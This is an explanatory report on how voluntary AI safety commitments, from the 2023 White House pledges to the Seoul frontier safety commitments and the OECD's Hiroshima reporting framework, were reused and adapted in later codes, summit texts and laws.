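# How voluntary AI safety commitments are carried into later government and summit processes

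## Voluntary AI pledges and the documents built on them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make to governments about how they will build, test and release their most capable systems. No law requires companies to make or keep these promises. The White House obtained the first major set in July 2023. Since then, governments and international bodies have reused the promises in codes, summit declarations, questionnaires and laws, often borrowing from one another. It is not obvious that this reuse achieves much. Each reuse might make a promise more exact, or it might only make companies answer the same question again.

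One example is the promise to set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a company promises to add safeguards or halt. Sixteen companies made this promise on 21 May 2024 at an international AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, describes the thresholds as the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Two years later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, put nearly the same words into a form. Question 1A of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is about how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", and a footnote names the Seoul commitments. More than 50 organisations had pledged to fill in the form when the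 OECD (2026) launched it on 28 May 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

The Seoul promise concerned frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, but each document defines them differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, traces how the definition changed within the White House pledges. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than anything then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so read literally, it applied to no product on the market. When more companies signed that September, the point of comparison became each company's own best model. The Seoul signatories chose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

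### Five kinds of document

Each document in this history builds on earlier ones. The documents differ in who writes them, whom they bind and what happens after a breach.

A company pledge is a text that a government and a group of companies agree on. It binds only the companies that sign, and only in honour. The 2023 White House text contains eight promises. One is red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, as an adversary would. Another is the protection of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. As Wang and colleagues point out, voluntary measures carry no penalties, and nobody created a mechanism to monitor these. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do all of it in a way that no outsider can confirm. The main sanction is embarrassment,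 if someone compares the company's conduct with its promises. This status is awkward to describe, as press reports on the US accord of September 2026 show. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) uses "morally binding" in its headline, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, uses "nonbinding".

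A pledge can also commit a company to write another document. In Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess severe risks and what they do when those risks become too high. Each company is the sole author of its framework, and the Seoul text allows it to make revisions if it explains them publicly.

A code of conduct is a list of recommended actions that governments agree among themselves and organisations may choose to follow. The main example came out of the Hiroshima Process, the work on advanced AI that the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a collection of the official documents, the G7 leaders endorsed the code on 30 October 2023, and it contains 11 voluntary actions. Companies do not sign the code, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no promise unless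 it has separately said it would comply.

Summit texts are declarations that governments make to one another. Ministers made one the day after the companies' promises in Seoul, agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If the ministers never produce those thresholds, other governments may complain, but no company will have broken a promise. Pledges and summit texts are easy to confuse because they often appear at the same event and cover the same subject.

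A reporting framework is a standard set of questions that organisations answer publicly about how they follow a code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD built the one for the Hiroshima code after the G7 wanted a way to monitor voluntary adoption. Brookings counted 39 questions in seven sections in the first version. The OECD requires participating organisations to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and it publishes the answers in full. The framework does not require them to have any safety practices. Many of the questions offer "No" or "Not applicable" as an answer, and a company could truthfully give those answers and remain in good standing.

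Some rules contain an equivalence clause, which accepts compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another. The OECD rules this out for reports completed under its framework, stating that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

Legislatures pass laws, which bind every company within their scope, including those that never agreed to them. A breach can bring a fine or an order to change a product. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, accompanies the Act. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties it helps them meet are legal ones that apply even to companies that don't sign.

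Binding policies do not necessarily outlast voluntary ones, however. President Biden's executive order on AI, also from 2023, placed mandatory requirements on developers, and the next administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

### Why governments ask and companies agree

A pledge needs only the companies' consent, whereas a government that wants a law has to draft it, pass it and wait for it to take effect. A law also may not reach companies abroad. The White House emphasised in 2023 that the signatories had chosen to act "immediately". In Seoul, Britain and South Korea got companies based in the United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates to agree to the same text, which no single legislature could have imposed on all of them.

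Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. This is an advantage while nobody is sure what a good safety test looks like. But voluntary measures are less likely to shift markets or reorganise supply chains, so steps that require many firms to act together may fail even when each firm is willing.

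At first, governments and their advisers mostly presented pledges as a stopgap. The 2023 signatories said they intended to follow theirs until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to the company xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

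Voluntary commitments meant as a stopgap can become the long-term arrangement. After the US accord of September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step. The accord does leave room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, includes the companies' voluntary commitments because they are the mechanism actually in operation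 for the most capable systems.

The companies' motives are harder to document, but influence over later rules is probably one of them. Anna Makanju of OpenAI described the Seoul commitments as promoting wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". A company whose existing policy becomes the common standard has little to change, and officials who later draft a law will start from a text the company helped to shape. David Zapolsky of Amazon called the commitments the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. Nick Clegg of Meta hoped for "continued streamlining of international initiatives", so the worry about duplicate work already existed in 2024.

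All three were speaking in a government press release, where companies are unlikely to express doubts. Reputation also matters. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it is changing nothing. The timing of the 2026 accord also fits a reputational motive, since CBS News reported that the executives signed as calls for tighter guardrails were mounting. None of this establishes why any particular company signed.

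### Four ways to take up an earlier pledge

When officials or companies write a new document, they can reuse an older one in four ways:

- They can name it. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments lists the US pledges and the Hiroshima code among the agreements on which they build.
- They can copy its content. The opening of the Seoul text repeats all eight White House promises, in the same order.
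- They can turn it into questions. Companies pledged at the New Delhi summit of 2026 to publish statistics on how people use AI, and the OECD made this question 20 of its form.
- They can make it compulsory. Companies promised red teaming in 2023, and the EU AI Act of 2024 requires adversarial testing from developers of the models that pose the greatest risks.

One document can do several of these at once. For example, Question 1A restates the Seoul promise as a question, keeps much of its wording and cites it in a footnote.

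Naming is the easiest of the four, because a drafter can cite an earlier pledge without carrying over any of its content. Copying and compulsion change more but are harder to prove. Red teaming was an established practice in computer security long before 2023, so European legislators could have required it without reading the White House text. A footnote or an official's statement is much better evidence that one document drew on another than a resemblance between them.

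### The documents by date

The numbers of signatories in the table below are not directly comparable, because they count companies for a pledge and governments for a summit text, such as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The number for a pledge can also grow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, found that four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments since the summit.

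The number of participants in the reporting framework depends on whether one counts promises to report or actual reports. Thirteen companies had committed to the framework when its first version launched, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 20 participating organisations by June 2025 and 25 by May 2026. It also counted 57 that had pledged to use the second version.

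The last two rows are about the same accord. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The deadline for outside auditors was the end of December, and control standards and board reviews were due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | Document | Kind | Issuer | Signatories or participants |
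|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Pledge | White House | 7 companies; 15 by September 2023; 16 with Apple in July 2024 |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Code of conduct | G7 | G7 leaders; no companies |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit text | Governments at the UK summit | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Pledge | UK and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 |
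| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Summit text | Governments at the Seoul summit | 10 countries and the EU |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Summit text | Governments at the Seoul summit | 27 countries and the EU |
| August 2024 (in force) | EU AI Act | Law | European Union | None needed |
| 7 February 2025 | Hiroshima reporting framework, version 1 | Reporting framework | OECD | 13 companies at launch; 25 organisations by May 2026 |
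| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Code tied to a law | European Union | Companies sign individually |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Pledge | New Delhi summit | Participating AI organisations |
| 28 May 2026 | Hiroshima reporting framework, version 2.0 | Reporting framework | OECD | 57 organisations pledged to report |
| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Pledge | White House | 6 companies |
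| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for the Joint Commitment | Addition to a pledge | White House task force and companies | The same 6 companies |

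## How the 2023 US pledges became the G7 code of conduct

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce their voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Just over three months later, the G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct that repeats much of the text of those commitments, in places word for word, but does not name any company.

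### The eight commitments

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to:

1. Red-team their models, using independent experts as well as their own staff, for every major public release within scope. Testers were to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias.
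2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company was to set up or join a forum for this.
3. Protect unreleased model weights. Only staff whose jobs required it would have access, the weights would stay in a secure environment, and a programme would look for insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
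5. Mark AI-generated audio and visual content with watermarks or provenance data (a record of where the content came from), and build tools that detect whether a company's own system made a given item.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy, and give more power to the staff who work on trust and safety.
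8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support education about the technology.

These promises differ considerably in how demanding they are. The third lists measures that an auditor could look for. The eighth commits AI companies to building useful AI, a promise that seems hard for any of them to break.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on the information-sharing pledge within five days of signing by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders had probably planned the forum before they signed, so its launch is weak evidence that the pledge changed their behaviour.

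Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written soon after the announcement, identifies several gaps. The promise to mark AI content excludes text, so it doesn't cover written disinformation. The commitments give no guidance on whether a company should publish its model weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other signatories. They also don't specify how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model, so under the wording of the first commitment alone, a company could find a dangerous capability in its model and still release it.

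### Which models the pledges cover, and for how long

The scope clause applies only where a commitment mentions particular models. It therefore limits five of the eight commitments, the more specific ones on red teaming, model weights, bounties, content marking and public reports. The three vaguer commitments, on information sharing, societal research and addressing society's challenges, have no such limit.

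The July clause covered only models that beat everything on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could have released new models for years without the clause applying to any of them. This mattered more in September, when eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to overtake GPT-4, so the July wording would have required little of them. This is probably why the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the new signatories, compares each company's new models with its own best model instead.

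The September text is looser in other respects. Signatories had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Their red teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A new sentence in the introduction states that companies' responsibilities depend on their role. The eight commitments stayed the same, and Wang and colleagues later argued that some of them still did not suit every signatory. For example, several of the companies that promised to protect model weights largely do not develop models.

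Apple signed the voluntary commitments on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). It had recently launched its AI product, Apple Intelligence.

The other important clause is about how long the pledges last. The companies "intend" them to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause gives no end date and doesn't specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company could argue that a European law had ended its pledge everywhere, or that only an American law could do so.

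Apple signed the pledges in July 2024, when President Biden's executive order on AI was nine months old and already placed some duties on developers. The White House was still collecting signatures, so it evidently did not think the order had replaced the pledges under the clause. Still, it had always described them as temporary. The July 2023 text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the White House announcement of the September signatories calls them a "bridge to government action".

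In the July text, the administration also said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI.

### The eleven actions of the G7 code

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions. The table compares both texts in full. "Widened" means that an action covers more subjects than the matching commitment, though some widened actions also call for less effort.

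| G7 action | White House commitment | Result | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development | 1. Red teaming | Widened | Adds nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, democratic values and chain reactions; red teaming becomes one example of a testing method |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | 4. Rewards for outside reports | Widened | Adds monitoring after release; bounties become optional |
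| 3. Report capabilities, limitations and uses publicly | 6. Public reports | Kept | Adds risks to human rights; reports should stay up to date |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Information sharing | Widened | Adds incident reports and information for the public |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies | None | New | Includes privacy policies and staff training |
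| 6. Invest in security controls | 3. Protection of model weights | Widened | Adds algorithms, servers, datasets and physical security |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Marking of audio and visual content | Widened | No longer limited to audio and visual content, but applies only "where technically feasible" |
| 8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks | 7. Research on societal risks | Widened | Adds disinformation, intellectual property and climate impacts; drops trust and safety teams |
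| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | 8. Society's greatest challenges | Kept | Global health and education replace cancer and cyber threats as leading examples |
| 10. Advance international technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | Mostly new | The pledges mention standards only for safety practices and content marking |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Part of 7 | Mostly new | The pledges treat privacy as a research priority and a general aim |
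| None | Scope clause | Missing | The code covers "the most advanced AI systems" and names no model for comparison |
| None | Expiry clause | Missing | The code is a "living document" for use while governments develop fuller rules |

The code covers more subjects than the pledges, but its provisions on each are often weaker. The companies had committed to set up bounties or similar rewards for outside reports, whereas the code encourages organisations "to consider, for example, facilitating" reports in this way. The companies had also said they would build tools to detect their own systems' output, but under the code organisations should "endeavor" to build them. The security provisions were weakened less, and the code still calls for storing model weights in a secure environment, limiting access and running a programme to detect insider threats.

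The code fills some of the gaps that Ee and O'Brien found. Its action on AI-generated content is broad enough to include text. Under the code, organisations should respond to the risks that testing reveals and, according to its introduction, should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The code doesn't define "substantial", so each developer can decide that its own model's risks are not substantial. The code gives no more guidance than the pledges on when a company should publish its model weights.

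One unusually concrete addition in the code is that testers should consider whether a single event could set off a chain reaction that harms "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The White House list covers harm on that scale only by implication, in its items on weapons and hacking.

### Evidence that the pledges fed the code

American officials announced the transfer in advance. The July fact sheet lists 20 governments, including every other G7 country, that the White House had already consulted on the commitments. The White House hoped the commitments would "support and complement" the Hiroshima Process. A week later, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote more directly in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the Process "to expand and internationalise these commitments".

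The US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) says the United States "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the Hiroshima Process, which led to the code. When the code came out, Inflection AI, one of the first seven signatories of the US pledges, described it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on existing commitments "like those made at the White House in July".

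These witnesses all had reasons to stress the American contribution. The State Department was describing its own diplomacy, and Inflection had signed the pledges. Other participants described the drafting differently. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) credits the work of G7 ministers and does not mention the US pledges. The code names the Hiroshima Process's guiding principles and the OECD's AI Principles as its foundations. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* describes the guiding principles as the joint work of the EU and the other G7 members, with help from a stakeholder survey.

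The wording settles most of this disagreement. Red teaming and watermarking were common ideas in 2023, so two groups of officials could have listed both without consulting each other, but they are very unlikely to have written the same qualifications independently. In both documents, the item on hacking ends with "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Both include insider-threat programmes "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". In both, provenance data should identify the model that made an item but not necessarily the user. The code also repeats the White House's list of steps towards a weapon, except that "design, acquisition" loses its comma and becomes "design acquisition".

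Another phrase in the code looks like a leftover from the White House text, which repeatedly refers to "companies making this commitment". The code's first action refers to "Organizations making these commitments", which is odd in a document that describes itself as voluntary guidance and has no signatories.

The US pledges and the G7 code may still have had a common source. On 31 May 2023, seven weeks before the White House event, the EU's digital chief Margrethe Vestager announced that the EU and the United States were drafting a voluntary code for AI companies. They planned to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal and invite companies to sign up, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly described the project as a draft set of voluntary commitments for businesses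 (CNAS 2023). MLex's *EU, US push for ‘global AI code of conduct’ by year-end* reported that Vestager hoped to finish before the G7's deadline at the end of the year.

American officials were therefore working on two sets of voluntary commitments during the same weeks, and they may have used the same passages in both. The G7 code's American wording could then have come through the transatlantic draft. But Blinken and Raimondo said that the White House commitments were to be internationalised, and the State Department later gave the same account, so the wording more likely came directly from those commitments. In either case, the shared passages are too similar to be a coincidence.

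### What Japan, the OECD and the other members added

The Hiroshima Process was under way before the White House had obtained any pledges. On 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Process by the end of the year through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a Japanese-language summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use of generative AI as suggested topics.

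That list explains much of the material in the code that is missing from the pledges. Governance policies became the fifth action, intellectual property appears in the eleventh, and disinformation appears in the first and eighth. The G7 leaders had chosen these subjects two months before the White House event, so they did not have to come from an American source.

The OECD's main contribution at this stage was a study of the risks and opportunities of generative AI. G7 ministers endorsed it on 7 September 2023, in the same statement in which they agreed to develop a code. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the ministers used the study to identify the risks members shared. The OECD therefore helped decide what the code should be about. The code resembles the White House text in the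 detail of what developers should do.

Japan then took the work to a wider audience during the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, where the G7 held an informal meeting and a session with outside groups on 9 October, according to a timeline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方*, 2023). The leaders published the code three weeks later. In December the ministers combined the code with the guiding principles and the OECD study in the G7's *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*.

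### Canada's parallel code

Canada, also a G7 member, wrote its own voluntary code that same summer. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) announced it on 27 September 2023, about a month before the G7 code. The Canadian code, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the federal industry department, has 18 measures under six principles, including accountability, fairness and human oversight of systems in use.

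Canada's code divides responsibilities more carefully than either of the other documents, assigning each measure to a system's developers, to its "managers" (the organisations that run it) or to both. It also includes more measures for systems that are open to the public. For example, a bank that runs a chatbot built by someone else should monitor it for harmful use but doesn't have to red-team it. Developers of public systems should arrange outside audits before release and describe the types of data they used in training, two measures that the White House commitments don't contain.

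Canada's list of measures leaves out most of the national security content of the US pledges. It does not mention model weights, insider threats, weapons or models that copy themselves.

Canada's code also covers different systems from the US pledges. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What We Heard* reports that some respondents to the public consultation wanted the code to apply mainly to "frontier systems", to match the American approach. The department instead covered advanced general-purpose systems already in use. Its *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples.

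The makers of all four are absent from the list of signatories, as are all seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023, although Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation. The Logic's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft welcome Ottawa’s work on voluntary code for generative AI* had reported that August that three of the seven responded favourably. Cohere, IBM and Salesforce signed both the Canadian code and the US commitments. The Canadian code had 46 signatories by March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), including Mastercard, BlackBerry, a charity for blind people and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers. That is more than signed at the White House, but few of them build the systems that the code was written for.

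Canada may also have influenced the G7 text. The department designed its consultation partly to support Canada's work on international codes. Both Canada's code and the fifth G7 action call for policies, procedures and training so that "staff are familiar with their duties and the organization's risk management practices", which has no equivalent in the White House commitments. The eleventh G7 action more loosely resembles a Canadian measure on checking training data for quality and bias.

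The matching sentence is good evidence that the two documents shared a draft, but it is poor evidence that Canada wrote it. Canada published first, but Canadian officials were helping to negotiate the G7 code at the time and could have taken the sentence from a draft of it. There is also no Canadian article like Blinken and Raimondo's, in which the two US officials announced beforehand that they meant to carry their own text into the G7.

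Like the White House, Canada presented its voluntary code as an interim step before legislation, in this case the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, according to *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, a guide by the law firm MLT Aikins. The code remained in place after the bill died.

### From named companies to any organisation

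Sixteen companies made the White House pledges, and nearly all were American. The State Department counted one foreign-based company among the eight that joined in September 2023. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies can all endorse the G7 code, and a European or Japanese developer can adopt it without joining a White House programme. Governments outside the G7 can show support by joining the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that share the Hiroshima Process's aims. By November 2025, 59 countries and regions had joined, according to *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

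The drawback is that the code binds no particular company. The White House commitments had named signatories, so Wang and colleagues could check whether each of the 16, including Meta, had kept its promises. Nobody could do the same for the G7 code in October 2023, because it came with no list of companies. The G7 leaders called on developers "to commit to the application" of the code, which left each developer to decide whether to do so and in what words. Inflection, for instance, listed all eleven actions and wrote "we support them all", which is a statement of support rather than a promise to carry them out.

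The code also gives governments more room to differ, since each jurisdiction can implement the actions in its own way. Under the code, organisations should act in proportion to the risks. Some of this flexibility is sensible in a document meant for both a university laboratory and Google, but it means two organisations can follow the same action and do quite different things.

The code improved in one respect on the pledges, which came with no monitoring. The G7 governments committed to propose monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others, to help organisations "stay accountable" for the eleven actions. The main result, the OECD's reporting framework, did not open until February 2025.

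## How the Seoul summit turned pledges into published safety frameworks

While the G7 governments were finishing their code of conduct, Britain was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain asked specific companies to publish their own safety policies, whereas the G7 code named no companies. In Seoul, six months after the Bletchley summit, companies promised to publish them by a deadline. By September 2026, twelve of the twenty companies that made the promise had published a safety framework.

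### The Bletchley request

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023).

On the same day, three days before the G7 released its code, the UK Government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes the nine areas of safety practice that Donelan had asked the companies to cover. A companion page lists the six companies' policies and one from Inflection, so all seven companies that had made the first pledges at the White House in July also answered the British request.

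Six of the paper's nine areas come from the US pledges, and the paper describes them as ones that "many leading companies committed to in July 2023": red teaming, reporting and information sharing, security for model weights, reporting of flaws by outsiders, marking of AI-generated content, and research on risks. They cover seven of the eight White House commitments, because the paper merges information sharing with public reporting. It leaves out only the eighth, on using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

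The other three areas are monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which became the basis of the Seoul promise. Under this approach, a company decides in advance how much risk is too much and which extra safeguards each level of risk requires. It also prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. This addressed the gap Ee and O'Brien had found in the White House pledges, which didn't link test results to release decisions.

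In the paper, a good threshold is one where different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached it. Companies might also set lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a model is less likely to jump past a dangerous level before safeguards exist. They would inform the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it.

The practices were voluntary, and the government called the paper a "potential menu" without recommending any particular combination of them. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had also welcomed other countries' work on voluntary measures "on an interim basis", while understanding of the technology improved.

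At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

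### Company policies that became the model

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, about five weeks before the British paper. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first document of its kind and say Anthropic developed it with the research organisation METR. They credit the researcher Holden Karnofsky with the general formula, an "if-then commitment", which requires certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened.

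The Seoul commitments drew inspiration from all three of these policies, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The British paper was probably an intermediate step between the policies and the commitments. Its term "responsible capability scaling" is close to the title of Anthropic's policy, and the government noted at the time that several companies were already putting the idea into practice.

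The paper and the Seoul text also define frontier AI in almost identical words, including the phrase "match or exceed the capabilities present in". Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently, and the UK government was involved in both documents.

A few companies wrote policies for themselves, officials turned those policies into a common promise, and other companies then wrote policies to keep it. One advantage was that everyone knew the promise was feasible, because three signatories had already published policies that would count. The drawback was that leading developers had largely set the standard by which governments would judge them.

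### What the companies promised in Seoul

The AGORA copy of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies manage risks effectively. They will:

- I. Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them.
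- III. Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds.
- IV. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it.
- V. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The second outcome is accountability, for which companies will:

- VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep commitments I to V.

The third outcome is transparency. Companies will:

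- VII. Publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.
- VIII. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking the framework, "if at all".

The fourth commitment contains the strongest promise, that "in the extreme" companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House pledges had nothing like this, and the British paper had only suggested that companies prepare to pause. The eight White House promises now take up a single sentence, as a list of current best practices.

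However, the strength of the promise to halt depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself without needing outside approval. Under the commitments, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The commitments omit the British paper's test that different observers should agree on that assessment, and its suggestion that companies tell the government whenever a model reaches a threshold.

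Governments could have narrowed this freedom by agreeing on thresholds themselves. Ministers aimed to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Companies were due to publish their own thresholds by the same date, so they could not wait for the ministers' proposals before setting them.

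### Who published a framework

The deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, the UK government added new organisations to its list of signatories. Comparing the original 16 names with the full 20 tracked in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the additions were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

The table lists the twelve companies that have published a framework. Most of the dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of the frameworks. The last three columns show what METR found in the versions current in December 2025.

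| Company | First framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
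| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | No | No | Yes |

Eleven of the twenty signatories met the deadline, counting xAI, which published a draft and replaced it with a finished version in August 2025. Nvidia was six days late. Six companies published in the nine days up to the end of the summit, which is good evidence that the deadline affected them. Without it, it is unlikely that all six would have finished in the same fortnight, though some might have written a framework eventually.

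After that, no new company had published a framework by the late summer of 2026, about a year and a half later. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories had none. Zhu, whose data run to the late summer of 2026, found the same twelve developers with frameworks.

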